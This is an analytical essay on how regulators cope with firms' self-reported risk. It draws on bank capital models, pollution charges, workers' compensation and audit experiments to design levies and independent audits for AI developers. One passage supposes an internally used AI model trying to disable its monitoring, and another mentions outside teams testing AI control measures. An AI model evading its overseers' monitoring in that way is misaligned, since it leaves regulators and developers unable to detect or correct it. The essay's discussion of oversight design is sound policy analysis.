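Regulators can compare banks' risk estimates for identical portfolios. Britain's Financial Services Authority did this in 2011 with a hypothetical set of loans and found that banks' estimates of its risk differed. The American data on shared loans allow the same comparison with real loans. A regulator could similarly ask all AI developers to assess the same model.

Comparing banks' estimates shows which banks differ from the rest, but not whether they are all wrong. If the true probability of default is 1.5% and every bank reports 0.8%, none of them stands out. Plosser and Santos also warn that banks that know they are being compared may report what they expect the others to report. A cautious bank might then lower an accurate estimate to match its rivals.

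Penalising failed predictions avoids this problem because it compares the estimates with events. But the penalty in the trading rules is mild. It raises the multiplier from 3 to at most 4, so even at the maximum penalty, a bank that understates its value-at-risk by a quarter has the same capital requirement as an honest one (4 × 0.75 = 3). Until the multiplier rises, its requirement is a quarter lower. Extra scrutiny and, in extreme cases, the loss of permission to use the model are stronger deterrents.

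Begley and colleagues suggest making the penalty depend on how scarce capital was when the bank understated its risk. They would also compare each bank's violations with the average for all banks in the same quarter, to separate understatement from bad luck. Jean-Edouard Colliard, an economist who modelled how banks strategically choose their risk models, considered penalties for large losses and rewards for truthful reports.

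Loan models are harder to test than trading models, which produce about 250 daily results a year. If a bank with 1,000 loans reports a default probability of 0.8% and the true figure is 1.5%, it will average 15 defaults a year instead of the 8 it predicted, which a regulator might notice. With 100 loans, the chance of a year without any defaults is 45% if the bank is right and 22% if the true figure is 1.5%, so a year without defaults is weak evidence that the bank is right. Defaults also cluster in recessions, which makes it easy to blame the economy for a model's errors. Plosser and Santos noted that the rules set no specific penalty for a loan model that performs badly.

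### A floor under the models

The committee's latest rules, Basel III, limit how much a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. The "output floor" keeps the modelled requirement at or above 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. The table shows the effect on a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard weights, again with a minimum of 8%.

| Risk-weighted assets under the bank's own models | Capital without a floor | Capital with the floor |
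|---|---|---|
| $90bn | $7.2bn | $7.2bn |
| $75bn | $6.0bn | $6.0bn |
| $60bn | $4.8bn | $5.8bn |
| $50bn | $4.0bn | $5.8bn |

The floor does not stop the bank from lowering its figure from $90 billion to $75 billion, but the bank gains nothing by going below $72.5 billion. A regulator could limit reductions in an AI levy in the same way. If a developer's share of the levy, based on revenue, was $2 million, a favourable assessment of its own risk could reduce its bill to $1.45 million but no further.

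The output floor was in effect in around 80% of member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025, according to the Basel Committee (2025), which allowed five years to phase it in. The older *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* projected that the floor would constrain 24% of banks by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021. Banks in the European Union now report under the final Basel III rules for everything except market risk (the risk of trading losses), according to the BIS, the organisation of central banks that hosts the committee. JD Supra reported that Britain postponed its start to 1 January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do.

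The United States is already stricter in one respect. Its largest banks must calculate their requirements using both their own models and the standard weights, then meet the higher figure, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. That amounts to a floor of 100% of the standard figure, so a bank gains nothing by pushing its modelled figure lower. In March 2026 the regulators proposed replacing these banks' models for loans with more detailed standard weights.

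They would, however, keep models for market risk without the Basel floor. According to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026), the standard calculation would be a cap. If it required $1 billion of capital, a bank whose model gave $600 million would hold $600 million, and a bank whose model gave $1.3 billion would hold $1 billion. Using a model could therefore lower a bank's requirement but not raise it, in the same line of business where Begley and colleagues found that banks understated their risk. Supervisors would have to approve the models for each trading desk, and a measure that takes more account of extreme losses would replace value-at-risk. Michael Barr, the only Federal Reserve governor to vote against the proposals, warned of an international "race to the bottom". Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman,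 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, expects a final vote by the end of December.

### Why not use simple weights for everything?

Simple weights ignore real differences in risk, which is why the committee allowed models. Suppose a bank can lend $100 million to a very safe company and earn $0.5 million a year after expected losses, or lend it to a shaky one and earn $1.5 million. If both loans have a weight of 100%, both need $8 million of capital, so the bank has an incentive to choose the shaky company and take more risk, even if it reports everything honestly. The floor can have a similar effect. A bank whose true figure is $50 billion holds as much capital as one whose true figure is $72.5 billion, so it can take on a lot more risk before its requirement rises.

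Behn and colleagues accept that Basel I's flat risk weights distorted lending, but conclude that simpler and more transparent rules would work better than banks' own models. Their evidence supports this for the overall level of risk, since the models gave lower risk estimates for loans that did worse. The evidence is weaker against using models to rank loans within a bank, because a model that halves every default probability still puts the borrowers in the right order.

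The American proposal is meant to make the standard weights more accurate without letting banks estimate probabilities. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would vary the weights for most property loans by the size of the loan relative to the property's value, and for consumer loans by the borrower's repayment history. An examiner can check both against documents. Company loans would still require judgement. An investment-grade borrower would have a weight of 65% instead of today's 100%, which would reduce the capital required for a $100 million loan from $8 million to $5.2 million. This would give banks an incentive to argue that a doubtful borrower was investment grade.

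## Pollution permits and workplace injury insurance

Two older schemes outside finance raise firms' charges after something has gone wrong. In England, a factory or waste site that breaches its environmental permit pays more for its supervision the following year. In most of the United States, an employer whose workers have been injured pays more for the insurance that compensates them. Past events are harder to dispute than a bank's forecast of defaults, but the firm that will pay for them is often the one that reports them.

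### How England scored polluting sites

The Environment Agency issues permits to England's refineries, chemical works, landfills and similar sites, and charges the permit holders annually. Until 2018 it set the charge for the most complicated sites using a system called Operational Risk Appraisal, or Opra. The agency's *Environmental Permitting Regulations Operational Risk Appraisal (Opra for EPR) version 3.91* (2017) lists the five things that Opra graded. Three described the hazard: the complexity of the site's activities, the amounts of pollution and waste its permit allowed, and its location. The other two described the operator. One covered its management systems and any recent enforcement action, and the other covered its compliance with its permit.

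Operators filled in a spreadsheet, and the agency reviewed their answers before confirming the grades. Many answers were easy to check, such as the distance to the nearest house. The emissions grade used the amounts the permit allowed, so an operator could not improve it by under-measuring its emissions. Answers about management were harder to check, and the Environment Agency's *Opra Scheme for Installations* (2017) let first-time applicants take credit for some procedures they were still writing, with the expectation that inspectors would probably check them on their first visit.

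Wales still uses Opra to set annual charges for its most complicated industrial plants. Natural Resources Wales' *Environmental Permitting Charging Scheme 2026/27* (2026) gives the points for each grade and a price of £119 per point. The calculation below is for an imaginary plant with one main activity.

| Attribute | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | D | 82 |
| Emissions to air | C | 20 |
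| Emissions to water | B | 10 |
| Emissions to land | A | 3 |
| Waste brought in | A | 3 |
| Discharges to sewer | A | 1 |
| Waste sent off site | B | 2 |
| Location | C | 20 |
| Operator performance | A | 10 |
| Total | | 151 |

The plant owes £17,969 before any adjustment for breaches. An E grade for operator performance would add £7,735, while cutting its permitted air emissions from the highest band to the lowest would save only £5,593.

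Good management therefore counted for a lot in the formula, but it is unclear how much it helped the environment. In a study of almost 800 British industrial sites, Dahlström (2003) found that a formal environmental management system improved some procedures but did not appear to make permit breaches less likely. Part of the Opra score may have rewarded good paperwork rather than better compliance.

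### Paying for breaches

England's charges no longer depend on an Opra profile (Environment Agency, *The model for the EPR charging scheme*). The agency now multiplies a fixed price for each type of activity by a percentage that depends on the site's breaches in the previous calendar year. The percentages come from the old system. The Environment Agency's *Permit Compliance* described keeping them as an interim measure, but they still apply. The table uses prices from the Environment Agency (2026) to calculate an oil refinery's bill.

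| Band | Points for breaches | Multiplier | Refinery's annual charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 95% | £110,373 |
| B | 0.1 to 10 | 100% | £116,183 |
| C | 10.1 to 30 | 110% | £127,801 |
| D | 30.1 to 60 | 125% | £145,228 |
| E | 60.1 to 149.9 | 150% | £174,274 |
| F | 150 or more | 300% | £348,548 |

The Environment Agency's scoring guide, *Waste operations and installations*, gives a breach 60 points if it could foreseeably have had a major impact on people or the environment, 31 for a significant impact, 4 for a minor one and 0.1 for none. For smells, noise, dust and pests, inspectors score the actual impact instead. One significant breach would move the refinery from band A to band D and cost it £34,855. One major breach would cost the same, because 60 points is also in band D. But inspectors also score the underlying management failure, which could push the refinery into band E.

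The agency justifies the multipliers by the extra work that badly run sites cause, as the OCC does for its surcharge on banks, but the charges match that work only loosely. Moving from band B to band D adds £29,046 to the refinery's bill, enough to pay for about 280 hours of work at the agency's standard rate of £103.80 an hour. The same move adds £690 to the bill of an intensive pig or poultry farm, enough for less than seven hours. The agency also bills operators by the hour for accidents that risk significant harm, because responding to one can cost far more than even the triple charge brings in.

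If an operator follows an agreed improvement plan or an enforcement notice to fix a problem, the agency may suspend further scores for that problem for up to six months, although the first score always counts. In its *Consultation on assessing and scoring permit compliance* (2018), the agency accepted that a site's charge might then fall short of the cost of regulating it. Some operators who responded complained that inspectors' judgements of impact were subjective and inconsistent.

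Operators measure many of their own emissions and send the results to the agency, which scores them every quarter. Suppose the refinery's data show one minor breach of an emission limit in each quarter. The resulting 16 points put it in band C, and it pays £17,427 more than if its data had shown none. The scoring guide sets no lower score for breaches that operators report themselves. Inspectors can find some breaches and neighbours notice smells, but a brief breach at a chimney may appear only in the operator's records. Outside auditors may not solve this, since those who checked polluting plants in India often reported false readings.

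No published study appears to have isolated the effect of the multipliers on compliance. The agency commissioned research on its charges after serious pollution incidents rose in some industries, according to RPA's *Impacts of Charge Variation Scenarios*. One concern was that higher charges might drive some operators to work illegally without a permit.

Researchers could run a better test with existing data. The Environment Agency's *Compliance Ratings (Waste and Installations)* covers 2015 to 2024, and Wales applies charge multipliers of 200%, 300% and 500% to waste sites in bands D, E and F, much higher than England's. If the charges deter breaches, Welsh waste sites should improve more after a bad year than similar English ones. But fewer recorded breaches could also mean operators got better at hiding them, so the researchers would need an independent measure, such as samples from nearby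 rivers.

### How injuries change an employer's premium

Researchers have studied this problem for decades in workers' compensation, the insurance that covers medical care and part of lost wages for people injured at work. Nearly every American state requires employers to have it. The insurer first calculates a premium from the employer's payroll and the dangers of its industry, so a roofer costs much more to insure than a bank clerk. It then adjusts the premium for the employer's own past claims, a step called experience rating.

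Most states use a formula from the National Council on Compensation Insurance, an industry body. It normally covers three years of claims, leaving out the most recent year. It divides the cost of each claim into a primary part, up to a set limit, and an excess part above the limit. The insurer multiplies the ordinary premium by

(A_p + W × A_x + (1 − W) × E_x + B) / (E + B)

where A_p and A_x are the employer's actual primary and excess losses, E is the total loss expected of a similar employer, and E_x is the excess part of that. W is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the employer's size. B is a stabilising amount that stops one claim from having too much effect on a small employer.

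For example, an employer might have an ordinary premium of $200,000 a year and expected losses of $300,000 over three years, of which $180,000 is excess. In this example, W is 0.2, B is $50,000 and the limit for the primary part is $20,000.

| Claims over three years | Multiplier | Annual premium |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | $110,857 |
| One of $300,000 | 0.77 | $154,286 |
| Fifteen of $20,000 | 1.41 | $282,286 |

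The last two employers had the same total claim costs, but the one with fifteen injuries pays nearly twice as much. A single catastrophe may be bad luck, whereas frequent injuries suggest that the workplace is dangerous.

Small claims are also the easiest to hide. In this example, an extra $10,000 claim adds $5,714 to the premium in each of three years, or $17,143 in total. The employer would save money by hiding the claim and paying the $10,000 itself. Most states that use the formula therefore count only 30% of a claim if the worker needed medical treatment but no compensation for lost wages. The $10,000 claim then adds only $5,143 to the employer's premiums, so hiding it no longer saves money.

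### Fewer injuries or fewer claims?

Deaths give the clearest evidence that the insurance makes work safer, because employers can rarely conceal them. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi (1990) compared job fatality risks across American workers with different levels of workers' compensation benefits, and estimated that fatality rates would be up to a third higher without the system. That estimate is for workers' compensation as a whole, and states with generous benefits may differ in other ways that affect safety. Christopher Bruce and Frank Atkins (1993) came closer to isolating the effect of experience rating. They found that death rates fell after Ontario introduced it in the forestry and construction industries in the 1980s.

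Other researchers have compared large and small employers, since a large employer's premium follows its own claims more closely. John Ruser's 1991 study of about 2,800 American factories found that recorded injuries rose when a state increased its benefits, but rose less at larger factories. One possible explanation is that higher benefits give workers more reason to claim, but also give strongly experience-rated employers more reason to prevent injuries. Another is that large employers are better at discouraging claims, which injury records alone cannot rule out.

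A 2007 review by Emile Tompa and colleagues found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries, but most of the studies available to them measured injuries by counting claims.

There is good evidence that employers also contest and manage claims. Douglas Hyatt and Boris Kralj (1995) found that experience rating in Ontario was associated with more appeals by employers against claims. Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon (2002) surveyed firms in Quebec and found that those with stronger financial incentives did more to improve safety and also managed claims more aggressively. Some of this is legitimate, such as contesting a false claim or finding lighter work for someone with a bad back. But Harry Arthurs, who reviewed the funding of Ontario's system in 2012, concluded that some employers had almost certainly been suppressing claims.

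To measure how many injuries go unreported, researchers need a source that the employer does not control. Harry Shannon and Graham Lowe (2002) asked Canadian workers directly. Of 143 workers with injuries that qualified for compensation, 40% had not claimed. This doesn't show that experience rating was the reason, since people also don't claim because the injury was minor or the forms were tedious.

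Another method, capture-recapture, compares two incomplete lists. Suppose employers record 400 injuries, clinics record 500, and 250 appear on both lists. Employers have recorded half of the injuries known to the clinics, so if they record half of all injuries, the true total is 800. The method assumes that appearing on one list does not affect the chance of appearing on the other. If employers also keep some injured workers away from clinics, the true total is higher. Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues (2006) used this method in Michigan and estimated that the official national survey of employers missed up to 68% of work-related injuries and illnesses. Answers to that survey are not used to set premiums, so employers evidently under-record injuries for other reasons as well.

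Researchers can also check whether minor injuries and deaths rise and fall together. Jan Boone and Jan van Ours (2006) found that in 16 rich countries, recorded non-fatal accidents fell when unemployment rose, but fatal accidents did not. The most likely explanation is that workers hid injuries when they feared losing their jobs. The same comparison could show whether a new charge has made workplaces safer, but only if there are enough deaths to count, and a single firm may go years without one.

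The least safe firms may also be the least honest. Tahira Probst and colleagues (2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical claims from an insurance scheme that covered their shared site. Contractors whose workers reported a poor safety climate in a survey had left out 81% of the injuries they should have logged, compared with 47% for those with a good safety climate. Basing charges on the logs would therefore have undercharged the contractors that most needed a reason to improve.

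Experience rating probably prevents some injuries, because the evidence on deaths is hard to explain by concealment. It probably also suppresses some claims, since better safety doesn't easily explain the evidence on appeals and claims management. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of a typical fall in claims comes from each effect.

### Charging for AI incidents

If an AI regulator raised a developer's levy for each incident the developer reported, it would create the same incentive not to report incidents. It would also penalise developers for monitoring their models closely. Suppose two developers each have ten serious incidents a year and report every one they notice. One monitors its models closely and notices eight, while the other notices three. At $200,000 per reported incident, the first would owe $1.6 million and the second $600,000.

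Now suppose the regulator charges only for incidents that someone else finds first, and that outsiders find half of the incidents developers miss. The careful developer missed two, so on average it pays for one, or $200,000. The careless developer missed seven and pays $700,000 on average. The developer with the worse monitoring now pays more, and neither can save money by withholding a report.

If the regulator charges for reported incidents, it has to make hiding an incident more expensive than reporting it. New York can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first failure to report a serious incident. If a developer caught hiding one also had to pay the $200,000 charge, it could lose $1.2 million. Under the earlier condition for honest reporting, the state would need to discover more than one in six hidden incidents to deter concealment.

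But a developer may lose more from bad publicity than from the levy. If news of the incident would also cost it $5 million in lost contracts, it would lose $5.2 million by reporting and $6.2 million if someone exposed the incident later. The state would then have to discover 84% of hidden incidents to make reporting the less expensive choice. Waiving the levy charge for prompt reports would reduce that only to 81%. Keeping the reports confidential would help much more, although customers and the public would learn less about the danger.

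American pilots can report mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The Environmental Protection Agency similarly waives the punitive part of its fines for firms that find a violation through their own audits, disclose it within 21 days and correct it. Firms that repeat the violation can lose this protection.

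Michael Toffel and Jodi Short (2011) found that firms that disclosed violations under the environmental policy and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Firms chose whether to disclose, so the better-run ones may have been more willing to do so. Still, the result suggests that a regulator need not treat a self-reported violation as a sign of a bad firm.

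Free disclosure gives up some deterrence, because a developer that reports promptly pays nothing extra for having had the incident. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994) showed how a regulator could keep most of it by charging those who report slightly less than the expected penalty for staying silent. With a 20% chance of discovery and a total penalty of $1.2 million, silence costs $240,000 on average, so a charge of $200,000 would still make reporting cheaper. If the chance of discovery were 10%, the same charge would encourage silence. Nobody knows how many AI incidents stay hidden, which is a good reason to start by charging nothing for prompt reports and a lot for late ones.

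None of these charges works if the chance of discovery is close to zero. Outsiders may notice when a public chatbot misbehaves, but they are unlikely to learn that a model used only inside a company tried to disable its monitoring. To find such incidents, the regulator would need access to the company's logs or reports from employees who could speak up without fear of losing their jobs.

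## Does it matter who pays the inspector?

A regulator that distrusts a company's own reports can require an outside audit. But the company usually chooses the auditor, pays the bill and can hire someone else next year, so the auditor has a reason to please it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which tested what happens when auditors no longer have that reason.

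### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 many of Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and reports the results to the plant and the regulator.

The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But many auditors charged too little to have taken all the samples, which suggested that their audits were not genuine. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), while plants reported paying 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could be had for as little as 10,000 to 15,000.

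The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the ordinary one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

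Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the ordinary system, where the auditors did not expect them.

### What the repeat readings found

The first two rows of the table count dust readings from boiler chimneys that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The last two rows give the researchers' regression estimates for all the pollutants.

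| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Dust just below the limit, ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| Dust just below the limit, new rules | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants within the limit, ordinary system | 85% | 56% |
| All pollutants within the limit, new rules | 67% | 62% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported only 7% of dust readings above the limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors were apparently inventing numbers that would attract no attention. Their readings clustered just under the limit. If plants had been deliberately polluting at that level to save money, the repeat readings would have shown the same cluster, and they didn't.

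The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems and reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors choosing to work under them. But the rules did not affect whether plants submitted an audit at all. Each year about three in ten failed to, and the researchers suspect that some of the worst polluters were among them.

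About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at every plant they could. Plants under the new rules polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. A fall of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit, on a common measure of how much oxygen waste water removes from a river. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the average effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

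The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Most of the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore seem to have reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

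The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution equipment, and brought benefits of about $7,300. The experiment was too short to show whether the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors they checked.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The best evidence on any single change is for the accuracy bonus, which began a year after the rest. Reported pollution under the new rules fell during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. Reports under the ordinary system stayed roughly flat. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so another change at the start of that year could explain the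 rise.

The evidence that the repeat readings helped is weaker. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked at a plant under the ordinary system became more accurate at such plants, presumably because they realised that anyone's work might now be checked. Higher pay probably did little by itself. Audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra income whichever plant they were visiting, yet still reported less honestly under the ordinary system.

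The study doesn't isolate the effects of random assignment or pooled payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win customers, even with some checks. If nobody checked the readings, an assigned auditor could take a bribe. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, an assigned auditor would have to skip some of the sampling.

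The central pool also differed from a levy because it was money raised for the study, and the plants under the new rules paid nothing into it. The experiment shows that auditors can become more honest when a plant loses control of its own auditor's fee, along with the other changes, but it didn't test whether they would be as honest if the whole industry funded the pool and could lobby to shrink it.

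### When bond issuers began to pay

The American bond market made the opposite change in the 1970s. Standard and Poor's (S&P), which grades bonds by how likely the issuer is to repay, charged the investors who relied on its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the issuers instead. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower on average. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain this, because it would have raised both agencies' ratings.

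The increase in S&P's ratings averaged about a fifth of a category. In an earlier summary of the study, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) estimated that this cut a bond's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, such as those of lower credit quality.

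A rating can also rise because the rater knows more. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches and found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. On this view, issuers share more private information with an agency they pay, and S&P's earlier ratings may have been too harsh.

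The pattern across bonds fits either explanation, since the issuers with most to gain from a generous rating may also be the ones outsiders know least about. Both could be true if issuer payment makes ratings more informative overall but too generous for the best customers. More recent evidence supports the idea that the best customers get overly generous ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

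Investors can want inflated ratings too. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Some investors have to hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so a generous rating lets them earn the high yield without holding the extra capital. Hospitals or banks that were required to use only AI models with a good audit report might similarly prefer a lenient auditor, and making them pay for the audits would not remove that bias.

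### Illinois lets developers choose

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines large developers by the same thresholds as New York. From 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has followed the Act's rules on safety plans and disclosure. The developer writes its own safety plan, so the audit mainly checks whether it did what it said it would do.

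The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but may not make the payment or its amount depend on the results. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety.

| | Gujarat, ordinary system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Drawn by lot | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | Central pool | The developer |
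| Can pay depend on the findings? | In practice, yes | Only on their accuracy | No |
| Repeat checks | Very few | 20% of readings | None required |
| Longest run with one client | Three years | New draw each year | No limit |

Illinois bans paying auditors by results, but the ban doesn't cover the income an auditor expects from future audits. Suppose an auditor makes $400,000 in profit on a $2 million annual audit. If a critical report lowers its chance of keeping the client by 50 percentage points, and it would otherwise have stayed for another five years, the report costs it $1 million on average. Each fee is still legal because none depends on the result. Auditors hired under the White House accord will face the same pressure.

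Illinois's auditors will still work under more public scrutiny than Gujarat's did. The lead auditor has to sign the report, which must describe the methods, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The developer has 30 days to publish it, with redactions for trade secrets and security. A large accountancy firm would also risk its reputation with thousands of other clients if it signed a false report. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors may care more about their reputations in markets with a few big firms, but they say recent American history suggests that concern for reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

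The Act sets a fine of up to $1 million for a developer's first failure to have an audit, but no penalty for an auditor who does one badly. It also doesn't require the audit report to state the fee. In Gujarat, low fees were an early sign that auditors were skipping the work, so publishing audit fees would be an easy improvement.

### Paying assigned auditors from a levy

Illinois already has most of what it needs to pay auditors from a common pool. From January 2027, a year before the audits begin, large developers must pay a levy to fund the Act's administration. Each developer owes a pro rata share of the state emergency management agency's estimated cost for the year, plus any deficit from earlier years. As in New York, the Act does not specify the basis for these shares. The legislature would have to amend the audit requirement so that the agency hired the auditors and added their fees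 to the levy.

With five developers and audits at $2 million each, the agency would need to collect an extra $10 million. If developers split this equally, each would pay the same $2 million as when it hired its own auditor, but it could no longer move its business to another auditor. If the agency chose auditors by lot, a critical report would not affect an auditor's chance of future work, and the $1 million loss in the earlier example would disappear. Choosing by lot would also prevent the agency from picking a lenient auditor for a developer it wanted to protect, as the Office of Thrift Supervision might have done for Washington Mutual.

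Repeating a fifth of the auditors' work would add about $2 million, or $400,000 per developer, if the repeat work cost as much as the original. A second team could check, for example, whether a developer ran the tests that its safety plan required before a release. A bonus on the Gujarat scale would pay the most accurate auditors about $780,000 more per audit than the least accurate. But ranking auditors works badly when there are only a handful, because somebody always comes last even if all are honest. The agency would do better to set a fixed standard of accuracy that every auditor could meet.

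The accuracy of AI audits would also be harder to judge than in Gujarat, where both teams measured the same pollutants with the same equipment. If two AI auditors disagree about whether a developer "substantially complied" with its plan, neither is obviously wrong. A bonus for matching the second team could then encourage auditors to give the conventional answer. The agency should probably base bonuses on factual findings, not on matters of judgement.

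### Scarce experts and secrets

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. AI has no comparable supply of auditors. The Korea Times opinion column *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) points out that the Act creates no licence or register of auditors. Accountancy firms know how to check whether a company follows its own rules but would have to add expertise in frontier models. Specialist evaluators have that expertise, but they usually test models rather than audit compliance, and many have research relationships with the developers. The Act bars only a financial interest, so an unpaid collaboration might be allowed, although the column says such relationships are forbidden.

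If six organisations were competent to do the audits and each developer had disqualifying ties to three of them, only three could be included in the random draw for that developer. A rule against auditing the same developer twice in a row would leave two. A developer could also narrow the choice deliberately by giving a contract to the evaluator it least wanted to face. The regulator would need to check when such ties began and, if necessary, have its own staff do the audit.

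The regulator would also have to set the audit fee. In Gujarat the researchers could base it on the regulator's standard charges for taking samples, but there are no standard charges for auditing a frontier developer. If the fee is too low, the auditor will cut corners, as auditors in Gujarat did.

Changing auditors often is also expensive. If a new auditor spends $500,000 learning how a developer works, yearly changes cost $2.5 million over five years, while three-year assignments cost $1 million. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex businesses for this reason. But long relationships may make ratings too lenient. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that firms with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms but did not default less often. The ratings benefit was larger for firms that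 had more reason to manipulate the information they gave the agency. A fixed, non-renewable term of about three years seems a reasonable compromise.

Each new auditor also adds people who know the developer's secrets. If a new team of ten came each year for five years, 50 people would learn them, compared with ten if one team stayed. Because there are so few auditors, the same organisation might also examine two rivals. A developer that chooses its own auditor can pick one it trusts with its unreleased models, but if auditors were assigned, it would have to give access to one it might not know.

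Illinois protects developers' secrets by letting them forbid auditors to take notes or make copies, and require them to read documents on the developer's premises. Some of this is sensible, since a stolen model could do great harm. But an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a critical finding, and a second team couldn't check the auditor's work from its papers. Developers would also have more reason to use these powers to obstruct an auditor they had not chosen. If the state assigned the auditors, it should set the security rules too.

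The 2014 bond study suggests a subtler problem, which is that a developer might volunteer less to an assigned auditor than to one it had hired. Illinois reduces this problem by entitling the auditor to all the materials it reasonably needs. That right is less useful when the auditor doesn't know what to ask for, which is another reason to assign auditors for several years.

ARI would eventually combine the two methods. For each area of risk, such as hacking or biological weapons, the developer would choose one accredited verifier and the government would assign another. If their findings differed markedly, this would prompt a review, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. Having both verifiers would allow the same kind of comparison that Jiang and colleagues made between S&P and Moody's.

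ARI lists five areas of risk, so five developers would produce 25 pairs of findings a year. Suppose the two verifiers in each pair always differed at least slightly. If the verifiers chosen by developers were no more lenient than those chosen by the government, they would give the more favourable finding in 18 or more pairs only about 2% of the time. That result would be good evidence of bias, though weaker if one verifier had carried out most of the examinations. Every examination would also need two qualified verifiers, and ARI accepts that no healthy market for them exists yet.

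## What a risk rating of an AI developer would rest on

Assigning auditors by lot can remove their incentive to rate a developer too favorably, but they still need reliable evidence. Anyone rating an AI developer would have to combine several kinds of evidence, and the developer produces most of it.

Capability tests check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. A rater would also want to know how well the developer guards its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Internal controls are the software and staff that monitor what AI does inside the company. A rater could also look at the developer's past incidents and at the risk reports in which some developers assess themselves.

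| Evidence | Who produces it now | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The developer, and outside testers it invites | Testers who write their own questions and can use unreleased models |
| Security of model weights | The developer's security staff | Government security agencies, or specialists who attempt a theft |
| Internal controls | The developer, from its own logs | Outsiders who try to get past the controls |
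| Incident records | The developer, and sometimes the people harmed | Officials with access to the logs, or employees who come forward |
| Risk reports | The developer | Reviewers who can read the full version and the data behind it |

Some of these checks already exist on a small scale. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that MLCommons keeps some test questions in reserve and rotates them, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. Three Google DeepMind researchers wrote that Google could not see the evaluator's questions. AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI audits, has defined four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits need deep access to unpublished information. A rater could attach such a level to each grade, so that readers could tell a B based on public documents from one based on the company's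 logs.

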